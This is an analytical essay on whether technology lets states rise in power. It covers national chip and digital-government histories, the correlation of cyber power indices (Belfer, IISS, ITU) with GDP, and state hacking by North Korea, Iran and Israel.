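Ding expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, stresses his view that China is much weaker at diffusion than most accounts suggest. If the long delays of earlier technological revolutions recur, it could take decades to find out whether he is right.

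### South Korea, Taiwan, Estonia and Kenya

South Korea is probably the best example of a country that rose through technology. In 1960 its income per head was under $200 a year. Samsung entered the market for memory chips in earnest in 1983, when South Korean income per head was about a seventh of the American level. It licensed a design from Micron, an American company, and lost money for several years while its parent group's other businesses covered its losses. About a decade after entering the market, it was the world's largest maker of memory chips, ahead of the Japanese companies that had overtaken American ones in the 1980s. Samsung was also lucky that in 1986, just as it was increasing its output, the American government pressed Japan into an agreement that raised the price of Japanese chips.

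South Korea rose in rank along with its chip industry. It is now among the world's fifteen or so largest economies, and its income per head at purchasing power parity passed Japan's around 2018. But chips can't have started this rise, because the economy had already been growing fast for two decades on textiles, steel and ships. The case also doesn't fit the leapfrogging model well, because in that model the leader neglects a new technology, whereas Samsung and its Japanese rivals made the same product in much the same way. Gerschenkron's account fits better, since the government directed cheap credit to a few large business groups that could bear losses for a long time.

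Taiwan began at a similar level. In 1976, when its income per head was roughly an eighth of America's, a government laboratory licensed an old chip-making process from the American company RCA and sent a few dozen engineers to learn it. In 1987 the government and the Dutch company Philips provided most of the money for TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. Established chipmakers mostly preferred to manufacture their own designs, so the leaders did neglect something new here, but it was a business model rather than a new technology. TSMC still took about thirty years to overtake Intel in making the most advanced processors. Taiwan became rich over the same period, again with help from many other industries.

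Comin and colleagues' data may make the later wealth of South Korea and Taiwan less surprising. East Asia had advanced technology in 1500, and Korean printers used movable metal type before Gutenberg did. On that evidence, the two countries' poverty in 1960 is as puzzling as their later wealth.

Estonia overtook other countries in one field, public administration. It was poor when it regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991, and in the mid-1990s its income per head was about a third of the European Union's average. But it had a well-educated population, a Soviet-era institute of cybernetics in Tallinn and few modern computer systems to replace. The government put schools online in the late 1990s, linked its databases through a shared system called X-Road in 2001, issued digital identity cards from 2002 and held the first nationwide elections with internet voting in 2005. Estonia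 came second to Denmark in the United Nations' 2024 ranking of digital government.

Estonian income per head has since risen to about four-fifths of the EU average. Joining the European market is a simpler explanation for this than digital government, because Lithuania also joined, started from about the same level and is now somewhat richer per head, with much less of a reputation for digital government. Estonia also remains a very small economy, with about 1.4 million people, so although its example is good evidence that a small country can govern itself well with computers, it does little to show that doing so changes a country's overall rank.

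In Africa, mobile phones overtook landlines, and mobile money overtook bank branches. Kenya had about one landline per hundred people when the mobile operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, in 2007. Ten years later, roughly seven in ten Kenyan adults had a mobile money account, far more than in most rich countries. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted about 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty. That is a large effect for one service, but Kenya's income per head is still about a fortieth of the American level. Kenya also did not become a maker of phones or network equipment, and M-Pesa began as a project of the British company Vodafone with a grant from the British government.

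Comin and Mestieri estimate that the landline telephone took an average of 49 years to reach the countries in their sample, and that the average country then used it about a third as intensively as Western countries did. For mobile phones, the lag was 14 years and the intensity was almost half the Western level. Their data set dates from 2009, so it misses much of the later growth in Africa. Poorer countries clearly did better with the newer technology, but they did not overtake richer ones in overall use.

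### Two powerful states that fell short

The Soviet Union had the world's second-largest economy for most of the Cold War, excellent mathematicians and a government that could build rockets and nuclear weapons. A team led by Sergei Lebedev had one of Europe's first computers running in Kyiv by 1951. But in the late 1960s the leadership chose to copy IBM's System/360, a range of machines from 1964, instead of developing its own designs. By the time the copies came into use in the 1970s, IBM was already selling the successor. Western export controls made it harder to get parts and tools. By the late 1980s the country probably had a few hundred thousand personal computers, compared with tens of millions in the United States.

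Soviet factory managers also had little reason to adopt computers, which might reveal hidden stocks or disrupt the output they needed to meet production targets. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network for managing the economy, but ministries fought over who would control it and the leadership never funded the full version. Ding's theory can explain why a state that was good at rockets did badly at computing. A rocket programme needs money and a few thousand specialists, while computers have to spread through offices and factories. The case also counts against the simple view that capability follows power, because Soviet computing was far weaker than one would expect from the size of the economy.

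Japan tried to take the lead in AI with its Fifth Generation project. From 1982 the trade ministry spent roughly 54 billion yen over about a decade on computers that would draw many logical conclusions at once from stored facts. The engineers built working machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that standard workstations could soon run similar programs for less money, and few businesses wanted the programs. The project never produced the large eventual gains that leapfrogging requires. Japan was rich, had a strong electronics industry and planned carefully, yet it chose the wrong method. A state that picks one approach to AI today runs the same risk.

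### How many states tried

People remember South Korea and Estonia because they succeeded, so they are poor guides to how often such attempts succeed or why. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed this problem in an earlier argument about fast-growing economies. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, saw that all five governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that weak unions helped countries grow. To test this, Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982.

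Among East Asian countries, labor repression explained 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it explained 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative, as many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as harshly. Geddes notes that her simple comparison cannot disprove the theory that repression aids growth, since other factors might be hiding a real effect. But it does show that the successful cases alone could not have established the theory. Choosing cases by region still selected for growth, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year per head, against 1.0 percent in Africa.

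The same reasoning applies to claims that industrial policy, or a digital identity card, moves a country up the rankings. Suppose sixty governments each try to leap ahead in some technology, and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, whatever it does. On average three will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 95 percent. Anyone who studied only the winners would find that they had something in common, perhaps a determined leader or a well-funded laboratory, and could easily mistake it for the cause.

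Nobody has a full list of attempts, but some failures are easy to find. Singapore's government backed a contract chipmaker, Chartered Semiconductor, in the same year that Taiwan founded TSMC. Singapore was richer than Taiwan at the time and at least as well governed. Chartered never caught up, and in 2009 its owners sold it to an Abu Dhabi investment company. France and Britain supported national computer companies from the 1960s and lost most of the market to American ones. Brazil closed its market to many foreign computers in the 1980s to protect local makers, then gave up in the early 1990s. The researcher Richard Heeks estimated in 2003 that about 15 percent of digital government projects in developing countries succeeded, 50 percent partly failed and 35 percent failed completely. These rough numbers come from a small set of surveys and reports, but they make Estonia look unusual.

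M-Pesa succeeded in Kenya but failed in South Africa, where Vodafone's subsidiary launched it in 2010 and closed it in 2016. South Africa was richer than Kenya, and far more of its people already had bank accounts, so fewer needed the service. This agrees with the leapfrogging model's claim that satisfaction with an older technology slows the adoption of a new one. It also suggests that a country can sometimes lead in a technology because it lacks a good alternative, in which case its lead is partly a result of poverty.

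A fairer test takes all the countries that started in a similar position and counts how many rose. The World Bank's *China 2030* (2012) did this for income. Of 101 economies that had middle incomes in 1960, 13 had high incomes by 2008. Equatorial Guinea got there through oil, and Greece, Spain and Portugal did so largely without leading in any new technology. Advanced industry played a large part in perhaps half a dozen cases, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. That is about one in seventeen of the original 101, and these few include South Korea and Taiwan, the usual models for other countries.

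## Cyber power rankings compared with economic size

Nye expected gaps in power to be narrower in cyberspace than at sea because many cyber weapons cost little. If he is right, countries' cyber power should match their GDP only loosely. Several organisations have ranked countries by cyber power since 2011, and the rankings do match GDP only loosely. But this is partly because the best-known ranking scores governments' intentions as well as their capabilities.

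### How the Belfer Center builds its index

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has published two editions of its National Cyber Power Index. The first, *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020), assessed how 30 countries use computer networks to pursue seven national objectives: surveillance at home, defence, control of information, foreign intelligence, commercial gain, destroying an opponent's infrastructure, and shaping international rules and technical standards.

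Each country receives a capability score and an intent score for every objective. The capability scores are based on 27 indicators. Indicators that measure totals, such as the number of people in military cyber units, tend to favour large economies, while those that measure rates, such as broadband speed, tend to favour rich ones. Higher internet use raises a country's capability score for surveillance and lowers it for defence, because a well-connected population is easier to watch and to attack.

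To put the indicators on a common scale, Voo and colleagues convert each one to a number from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value)/(highest value − lowest value).

One extreme value can push the other countries' scaled values close together. If three countries have 100, 1,000 and 10,000 military cyber staff, their scaled values are 0, 0.09 and 1, so the second country scores almost as low as the first despite having ten times the staff.

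The intent score comes partly from official strategies, budgets and statements. For most objectives, half the score depends on a database kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A country gets full marks for that half if the database attributes at least one relevant cyber operation to it.

The index then multiplies the two scores for each objective x and adds up the results:

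cyber power = Σ (capability in x × intent in x).

A country with a capability of 60 and an intent of 0.4 gets 24 points for an objective, while one with a capability of 40 and an intent of 0.8 gets 32. Publicity about hacking can therefore greatly affect a country's score. If a country earns half the available marks for its documents, its intent is 0.25 with no publicly attributed operations and 0.75 with at least one, so the first attribution triples its score for that objective. More attributed operations also raise its capability score.

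Countries score higher on the index if they do well across many objectives, because all objectives count equally. Iran did badly in 2020 partly because of low scores on defence, commerce and international rules, but those weaknesses don't matter much to a country under attack from Iranian hackers.

### The match with GDP

The calculation below compares the cyber power ranks of the top ten countries in 2020 with their ranks by nominal GDP that year, using World Bank figures. As before, d is the difference in rank.

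| | Cyber power rank | GDP ($ trillion) | GDP rank among the ten | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 21.4 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 14.7 | 2 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2.7 | 5 | 4 |
| Russia | 4 | 1.5 | 8 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 25 |
| France | 6 | 2.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Germany | 7 | 3.9 | 4 | 9 |
| Canada | 8 | 1.7 | 7 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 5.1 | 3 | 36 |
| Australia | 10 | 1.3 | 9 | 1 |

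The last column adds up to 92, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 92)/(10 × 99) = 0.44. Two unrelated orderings of ten countries would agree this well about one time in ten, so 0.44 is weak evidence of a relationship. Japan and the Netherlands contribute 61 of the 92.

The 2020 chart ranks 29 countries and leaves out North Korea, for which reliable data were scarce. Across all 29, the rank correlation with GDP is 0.58.

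The second edition, *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), ranked all 30 countries. The table gives both rankings and each country's place in the group by nominal GDP in 2022. North Korea publishes no GDP figures, but the usual outside estimates put it last.

| | 2020 rank | 2022 rank | GDP rank, 2022 | d² for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
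| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Russia | 4 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Australia | 10 | 5 | 12 | 49 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 6 | 16 | 100 |
| South Korea | 16 | 7 | 13 | 36 |
| Vietnam | 20 | 8 | 23 | 225 |
| France | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Iran | 23 | 10 | 25 | 225 |
| Germany | 7 | 11 | 4 | 49 |
| Ukraine | 25 | 12 | 27 | 225 |
| Canada | 8 | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| North Korea | – | 14 | 30 | 256 |
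| Spain | 12 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 16 | 3 | 169 |
| Singapore | 18 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
| New Zealand | 15 | 18 | 26 | 64 |
| Israel | 11 | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Sweden | 13 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 26 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| Switzerland | 17 | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Turkey | 22 | 23 | 17 | 36 |
| Egypt | 29 | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| Estonia | 14 | 25 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 21 | 26 | 5 | 441 |
| Italy | 28 | 27 | 10 | 289 |
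| Malaysia | 19 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Lithuania | 27 | 29 | 28 | 1 |
| Brazil | 24 | 30 | 11 | 361 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2,682, which gives a correlation of 1 − (6 × 2,682)/(30 × 899) = 0.40. GDP revisions could swap the ranks of a few economies of similar size, but each swap would change the correlation by only about 0.01. India, Brazil and Italy account for 41 percent of the sum of squared differences, and without them the correlation would be 0.61. Adding North Korea explains little of the fall since 2020, because the correlation for the other 29 countries is 0.44.

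The 2020 figure falls from 0.58 to 0.44 when only the top ten countries are included. Those ten were all fairly large economies, and the biggest was about 23 times the size of the smallest. Across the full list, the American economy was roughly 700 times the size of Estonia's. GDP predicts the order of countries more easily when their economies differ that much, so keeping only the top ten removes much of what GDP could explain.

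In 2022, however, the top ten match GDP far better than the full list does, with a correlation of 0.78. Vietnam and Iran had entered the top ten, so the largest GDP in the group was more than 60 times the smallest. Both ranked near the bottom of the ten, as their GDP would predict. Limiting the comparison to the top ten also removed large economies with low scores, such as India, Brazil, Italy and Japan. As in Geddes's study of fast-growing economies, choosing countries by their success can distort a relationship in either direction, so the full list is the better test.

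Voo and colleagues also compared the 2020 index with GDP per head. They describe the relationship as positive and roughly linear, with China as a notable outlier, but give no coefficient. The rank correlation across the 29 countries is about 0.53, much the same as for total GDP. By 2022 the correlation had fallen to about 0.24 across all 30 countries, as Vietnam, Iran and Ukraine rose in the index and rich countries such as Switzerland and Sweden fell.

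### What scoring intent does to the order

The 2020 edition also ranks countries by capability alone, and that ranking matches GDP much better at the top. Ordering the ten leaders by capability raises the rank correlation with GDP from 0.44 to 0.83. Russia was tenth in capability but fourth in intent, and came fourth overall. Intent also lifted the Netherlands from ninth to fifth. South Korea was sixth in capability but eighteenth in intent, so it fell to sixteenth overall, and Singapore fell from seventh to eighteenth.

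Scoring intent changed the order of individual countries more than it changed the overall relationship with economic size. Across all 29 countries, the correlation with GDP is 0.56 for capability, 0.49 for intent and 0.58 for the combined index. Voo and colleagues report that weighting each capability equally does not substantially affect the ranking, but the ten-place difference for South Korea is substantial.

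Including intent makes sense if cyber power means the influence a state exerts, since an unused capability may influence nobody. It is less useful for testing whether a country's economy predicts what the country could do. A government can publish a new strategy in months but needs years to train thousands of engineers. South Korea's low intent score in 2020 is a poor guide to how dangerous the country would be in a war.

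### Who rose in 2022, and why

Most of the interesting changes between the two editions involve six countries. Their intent ranks, taken from the charts in both editions, changed as follows.

| | Overall rank, 2020 to 2022 | Intent rank, 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Australia | 10 to 5 | 8 to 4 |
| South Korea | 16 to 7 | 18 to 11 |
| Vietnam | 20 to 8 | 16 to 3 |
| Iran | 23 to 10 | 10 to 7 |
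| Ukraine | 25 to 12 | 21 to 9 |

The text of the 2022 edition gives slightly different figures for some of these ranks. It ranks Iran 22nd and Ukraine 29th overall in 2020, and South Korea ninth and Ukraine sixth in intent in 2022.

South Korea and Vietnam rose in the rankings because of higher intent scores. Voo and colleagues report that both countries' capability stayed about level. Intent also explains most of Ukraine's rise, since its capability rank improved by only two places. Russia passed Britain mainly because databases recorded more Russian operations for commercial gain and destruction.

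The report does not explain Australia's rise, but its charts suggest that intent played a large part. Australia ranked second in intent to destroy an opponent's infrastructure but 26th in capability. Its result in network defense is a more substantial achievement, because it ranked first in intent and second in capability.

Iran, which climbed from 28th to 15th, is the one clear case of a higher capability score. Voo and colleagues attribute the rise to destructive operations, surveillance and amassing wealth, an eighth objective that they first scored in 2022. They measured capability for this objective only by the number of recorded attacks carried out for financial gain. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored above zero. Russia did not, because the index did not count the criminal gangs that operate from its territory.

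A change of method seems to have helped Iran too. In 2020 the United States ranked first in surveillance capability, Iran 26th and Vietnam 27th. Two years later Vietnam ranked second, Iran fourth and the United States 19th. American agencies are unlikely to have lost that much ability in two years, so the shifts probably owe more to changes in the indicators than to changes in the countries. The 2022 edition also drew on a second database of attacks and raised the number of capability indicators to 29. Its foreword warns against treating it as a linear step from the first edition. The rise of these countries is therefore poor evidence that cyber technology shifted power among states between 2020 and 2022.

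The Belfer Center has apparently not published a third edition of its cyber power index. Its *Cybersecurity Strategy Scorecard* (2025) refers to the 2022 index as a past project. The scorecard grades the written strategies of seven countries against 70 criteria, so it doesn't measure their power.

### What other rankings reward

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, relies more on expert judgement. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assesses 15 states in seven categories and sorts them into three tiers. According to OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*, the categories include strategy, intelligence, security, global leadership, offensive capability, and how far a country's economy benefits from and depends on digital technology.

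Only the United States reached the top tier, for states with world-leading strengths in every category. Breaking Defense lists China, Russia, Australia, Canada, Britain, France and Israel in the second tier. National Technology News' *UK 'second tier' cyberpower* lists India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam in the third, which had some strengths but significant weaknesses.

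The rank correlation between the IISS tiers and GDP in 2021 is about 0.53, counting countries in the same tier as tied. With income per head, it is about 0.84. Five of the seven countries in the second tier have high incomes, while Japan is the only high-income country in the third. Income may matter because it pays for the institutions and industries that the IISS values. In the South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace*, Greg Austin of the IISS attributes the United States' lead over China mainly to the more advanced US digital economy.

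But the IISS selected the United States and its close intelligence partners, three capable allies, four states that these countries see as threats, and four at earlier stages of development. This selection produced some of the correlation, because the allies are rich and the states at earlier stages are not.

The country chapters also show why economic size can be a poor guide to cyber power. India has a very large economy and faces serious security threats, but it set up its main civil and military cyber coordinating bodies only in 2018 and 2019, according to the IISS. Close ties with the United States give Britain and Israel access to strengths that don't appear in their own GDP. Alliances may therefore explain part of the gap between a country's cyber ranking and its economic size.

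A second volume covers ten more countries. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, it places Germany and the Netherlands among the world leaders and praises Estonia and Singapore for their security. Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria appear to care more about putting their economies online than about cyber intelligence, because they face few external threats. This could help explain why Brazil ranks last in the Belfer index despite its large economy, since a government that can afford cyber forces may have little reason to build them. The IISS has since moved towards studying how states use cyberspace, with a Cyber Power Matrix. *Redefining state influence in cyberspace* (Naicker, 2024) describes the matrix as a trial version, with a full launch planned for 2025.

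The Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, instead assesses whether countries have taken recommended steps such as passing cybercrime laws, setting up emergency response teams, training people and cooperating with other governments. It relies heavily on what governments report about themselves and does not score attacks.

Small and fairly poor countries can do very well on these terms. Columbia's school of international affairs (SIPA) lists the top ten of an index that matches the ITU's 2017 edition: Singapore, the United States, Malaysia, Oman, Estonia, Mauritius, Australia, Georgia, France and Canada. The latest edition, from 2024, replaced individual ranks with five tiers. The top tier contains 46 countries, including Rwanda, Tanzania and Bangladesh, while China, Canada and Israel are in the second. Passing a law or founding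 a response team costs little compared with building an intelligence agency, so the ITU index is good evidence that poor countries can adopt sensible policies but weak evidence that they can stop a determined attacker.

Voo and colleagues found a positive relationship between their 2020 index and the ITU's but didn't give a coefficient. Egypt, Lithuania, Turkey and Saudi Arabia scored well on the ITU's index but poorly on Voo's. These differences are unsurprising, since a country can organise its defences well without wanting to spy on others.

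In 2011 the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published an early ranking of cyber power in the 19 countries that belong to the G20 group of large economies. Its definition of cyber power, quoted by the Indian defence researcher Cherian Samuel, combined withstanding attacks with having the digital infrastructure for "a productive and secure economy". Its 39 indicators covered law, economic and social conditions, technology infrastructure and industry's use of technology, but not the ability to attack.

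The first ten places went to Britain, the United States, Australia, Germany, Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, Italy and Brazil. The top nine were all high-income countries, of which the group had ten. China, already the world's second-largest economy, was outside the top ten, and India came 17th. The index therefore tracks income per person much more closely than economic size. Part of this relationship comes from the index's design, because higher income raises many of the things it measures. AI rankings have the same problem.

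### Chosen countries, estimated data and secret capability

The Belfer team began with five states often called cyber superpowers, then added states with known hacking groups and others with a reputation as rising powers. Poor countries mostly entered the sample because they had shown some interest in cyber operations. The sample therefore leaves out most countries with small economies and little cyber capability, whose inclusion would support the idea that capability follows power.

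The effect could be large. If the 2022 list also included 70 smaller economies that all scored below the original 30, the expected overall rank correlation would rise from 0.40 to about 0.64, even if GDP were unrelated to the order of those 70. A paper that the Belfer Center published shortly before the first index argues that small countries can gain more influence through cyber operations than through traditional means, but that power of all kinds has mostly consolidated in already powerful states. A low correlation among 30 selected states doesn't contradict this.

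Missing data probably push the correlation the other way. Voo and colleagues used only indicators with figures for at least 21 of the 30 countries. In 2022 they filled the gaps either from related indicators or from countries with similar populations, economies and locations. Estimates that depend on the size of a country's economy will tend to agree with GDP. They estimated the number of military cyber staff for nine countries, including India, Vietnam and Ukraine. For North Korea, they estimated all ten indicators on their list of gaps.

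None of the rankings captures much of what governments keep secret. Voo and colleagues suspect that secrecy explains Israel's low rank, and they expect it to lower the scores of China, Iran and North Korea too. Researchers also publish more in English about rich Western countries, which may raise those countries' scores. The IISS also concedes that secrecy keeps its ranking from being definitive.

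Counting known attacks is a poor way to measure cyber power. In the Belfer index, a crude attack counts as much as a sophisticated one, because public information rarely shows how difficult an operation was. Operations that the victim never noticed or never disclosed don't count at all. A country with a skilled intelligence agency that nobody catches can therefore score below one with a clumsy agency whose attacks make the news.

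## Cyber operations by poor and small states

Rankings estimate states' cyber capabilities, while incident databases record the operations that have been detected. Several states with small economies appear in these databases far more often than their wealth would predict, and North Korea has stolen sums that are very large relative to its economy.

### Who appears in the records

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists publicly known operations by states since 2005. It names 34 countries as suspected sponsors. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for 77 percent of the operations, and the other 30 countries average less than 1 percent each. Known operations are highly concentrated, but not in the richest countries. At market exchange rates, Russia produces about 2 percent of world output, Iran well under 1 percent and North Korea about 0.03 percent.

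The tracker listed only sixteen suspected sponsors when it launched in 2017, according to the council's announcement, *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Mexico were among the newcomers. More states have probably taken up hacking since then, but investigators have also become better at catching them.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, records operations by criminals as well as states. Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, count 162 operations added to the database in the second quarter of 2026. Iran topped the list of attacking countries for the first time, with 13. But about 44 percent of the operations, roughly 71, were unattributed, so the true order could be quite different.

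Neither the United States nor Israel is among the seven suspected countries of origin for that quarter, although both were in conflict with Iran. Both probably carried out operations that are missing from the record, because the public evidence comes largely from Western companies and governments, which write mostly about attacks on their own side. The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that its tracker over-reports incidents in countries where English is widely spoken. A state that hacks American companies is therefore more likely to appear in the tracker than one that hacks Iranian ministries.

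Figures for a recent quarter will also miss a lot of espionage because of delays in disclosure. In EuRepoC's *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (2024), the attackers themselves advertised 21 percent of the operations recorded in 2023, but data thefts became public an average of 7.7 months after the intruders first got in, and intrusions with no visible misuse after an average of 12.8 months.

Investigators can agree on which country an attack came from but disagree about which group carried it out. EuRepoC (2026) reports that after an attack on Poland's energy grid, the Polish response team saw similarities to a group that American authorities link to Russia's domestic intelligence service, while two security companies blamed a different Russian group. That dispute doesn't affect a count by country, but confusing states with criminals does. For example, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues describe a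 ransomware operation that turned out to have links to an Iranian state group.

The Dyadic Cyber Incident dataset, started by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, includes only incidents between pairs of rival states. Researchers can use it to compare rivals that attacked each other with rivals that did not. But it leaves out skilled states that have no rival, as well as spying between friendly states.

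### North Korea

South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's national income was $33.8 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). That is 1.8 percent of the South Korean figure, and income per head is 3.6 percent of the South's. Yet *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, estimates that North Korean hackers have carried out 100 cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 and stolen $7.4 billion in 2026 alone. The exchange Binance lost $6.36 billion of that in late October, in a theft the FBI has blamed on North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

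Government estimates are available for earlier years. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, published the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which covers 2024. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) includes the American figure for 2025.

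| | Amount | Share of 2025 national income |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts in 2024 | at least $1.19 billion | 4% |
| Thefts in 2025 | more than $2 billion | 6% |
| Thefts in 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | 22% |
| Binance theft alone | $6.36 billion | 19% |
| Binance money still in the thieves' hands | $2.4 billion | 7% |

Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, puts the Binance theft at 22 percent of GDP rather than 19. The percentage depends on the estimate of the economy's size. Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025* gives a real GDP, which values output at a fixed year's prices, of $26.6 billion, and the theft would be 24 percent of that.

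North Korea can spend much less than it steals. Companies that issue cryptocurrencies and the overseers of one payment network froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, and the people who launder the rest take a cut. The income is also irregular. Five thefts make up $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion total, and from 2017 to 2025 the average was about $0.6 billion a year, or 2 percent of national income. Lee cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion in foreign income since 2022 from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, so its conventional forces and weapons factories have earned it more than hacking has.

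Lee describes a North Korean system that selects pupils with a talent for mathematics and science, gives them three to five years of specialised training and sends the best to elite universities. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, Moranbong University supplies talented graduates, often from well-connected families, to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency. The bureau commands the most capable units. After early successes against banks, it set up a specialised team in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency. Other units spy on foreign governments or steal designs from arms companies.

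Even a very poor country can afford a force like this. In 2022, South Korea's defence ministry estimated that the North had about 6,800 cyber personnel. If each cost $10,000 a year, several times the average North Korean income, the total would be $68 million, or 0.2 percent of national income. The country also needs a government that can find talented children and decide what they will do for a living, which is a narrow and coercive kind of state capacity that is hard to infer from GDP.

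North Korea also relies on other countries. The monitoring team found that the North used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money, and traders in China to turn cryptocurrency into cash. The team describes the North's cyber programme as "approaching" those of China and Russia in sophistication. All eleven governments on the team oppose North Korea and want stricter sanctions, so they have some reason to stress the threat, but the sums stolen make it hard to dismiss.

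### Iran and Israel

Iran is much poorer than its main opponents, though it is neither small nor among the poorest countries. It expanded its cyber forces after 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In 2012, attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran.

More than half of the Iranian government operations that Zettl-Schabath and colleagues recorded in the second quarter of 2026 came from one group, Handala. It stole and published data from an Israeli centre for Holocaust survivors, a news outlet for Iranian exiles and a Californian water company. Handala also claimed it could have cut off access to water, but experts found no evidence that it had reached the company's control systems. In earlier attacks, including one on the American medical equipment maker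 Stryker, it had largely paralysed its victims' networks. Iran can therefore cause disruption and also gets publicity from attacks that achieve less than Handala claims.

Israel has about 10 million people, but its income per head is similar to Britain's. Conscription gives Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, the unusual advantage of screening each year's school leavers and choosing among them before universities and companies do. Former members have founded many cybersecurity companies, including Check Point, so the army also trains people for a civilian industry that it can later buy from.

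Most researchers believe that Israel and the United States built Stuxnet together, though neither has admitted it. The group Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, has since stopped production at an Iranian steelworks and disabled most of Iran's petrol stations. In June 2025 it destroyed about $90 million held by an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. Israel is a counterexample to the idea that cyber capability follows economic size, but it fits fairly well with the idea that capability follows income per head.

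### Is cyber a weapon of the weak?

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay uses Stuxnet to argue that cyber weapons slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones. Few states could have assembled what the operation needed, which included years of planning, detailed intelligence about one factory, and experts on centrifuges as well as software. Even so, it probably destroyed only about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran soon replaced them.

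In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that the advantage should be assessed for a particular attacker and defender, not for cyberspace in general. She compares the value of an operation minus its cost to the attacker with the value of defence minus its cost to the defender. These costs depend heavily on how well each organisation manages its people and systems. She estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend itself and recover. But the stakes were probably worth about a hundred times the costs to both sides, so the costs are unlikely to have decided what they did.

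Slayton's approach helps explain why North Korea and Stuxnet seem to support opposite conclusions. A cryptocurrency exchange holds billions of dollars that a thief can move within minutes, and its defences may depend on a few employees. A stolen billion dollars is worth 3 percent of North Korea's national income, but about 0.003 percent of America's. A poor state therefore has much more reason to look for badly defended money, even if it is no better at stealing. Lindsay's argument still holds for sabotage of a well-guarded industrial site, which North Korea is not publicly known to have achieved.

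More than forty states have announced a military cyber command, but Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that few can use one effectively. They need people, knowledge of software flaws, tools, infrastructure and an organisation to coordinate them, and he considers people the most important. Tools stop working as defenders repair the flaws, so a state has to keep paying for new ones. A soldier who must disable a particular system at a set time also has a harder job than a thief, who can try hundreds of companies until one makes a mistake. North Korea's success at theft is therefore only modest evidence that poor states can build effective military cyber forces.

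### Which states set up military cyber units

Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, collected data on 194 states from 2000 to 2017 to see which ones had a military unit for computer network operations. He used logistic regression, which fits the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where p is the probability that a country has a unit in a given year and each x is a characteristic of the country. Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^b. Craig fitted four versions of the model with slightly different variables. The last column below comes from the version with the largest coefficient for GDP per head. It gives the predicted probability of having a unit when one characteristic rises from its average by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries) and the others stay at their averages.

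| | Coefficient across versions | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | 0.05 to 0.33 | 10% to 16% |
| Programming skill | 1.30 to 1.54 | 12% to 33% |
| Number of rival states | 0.77 to 1.02 | 12% to 28% |

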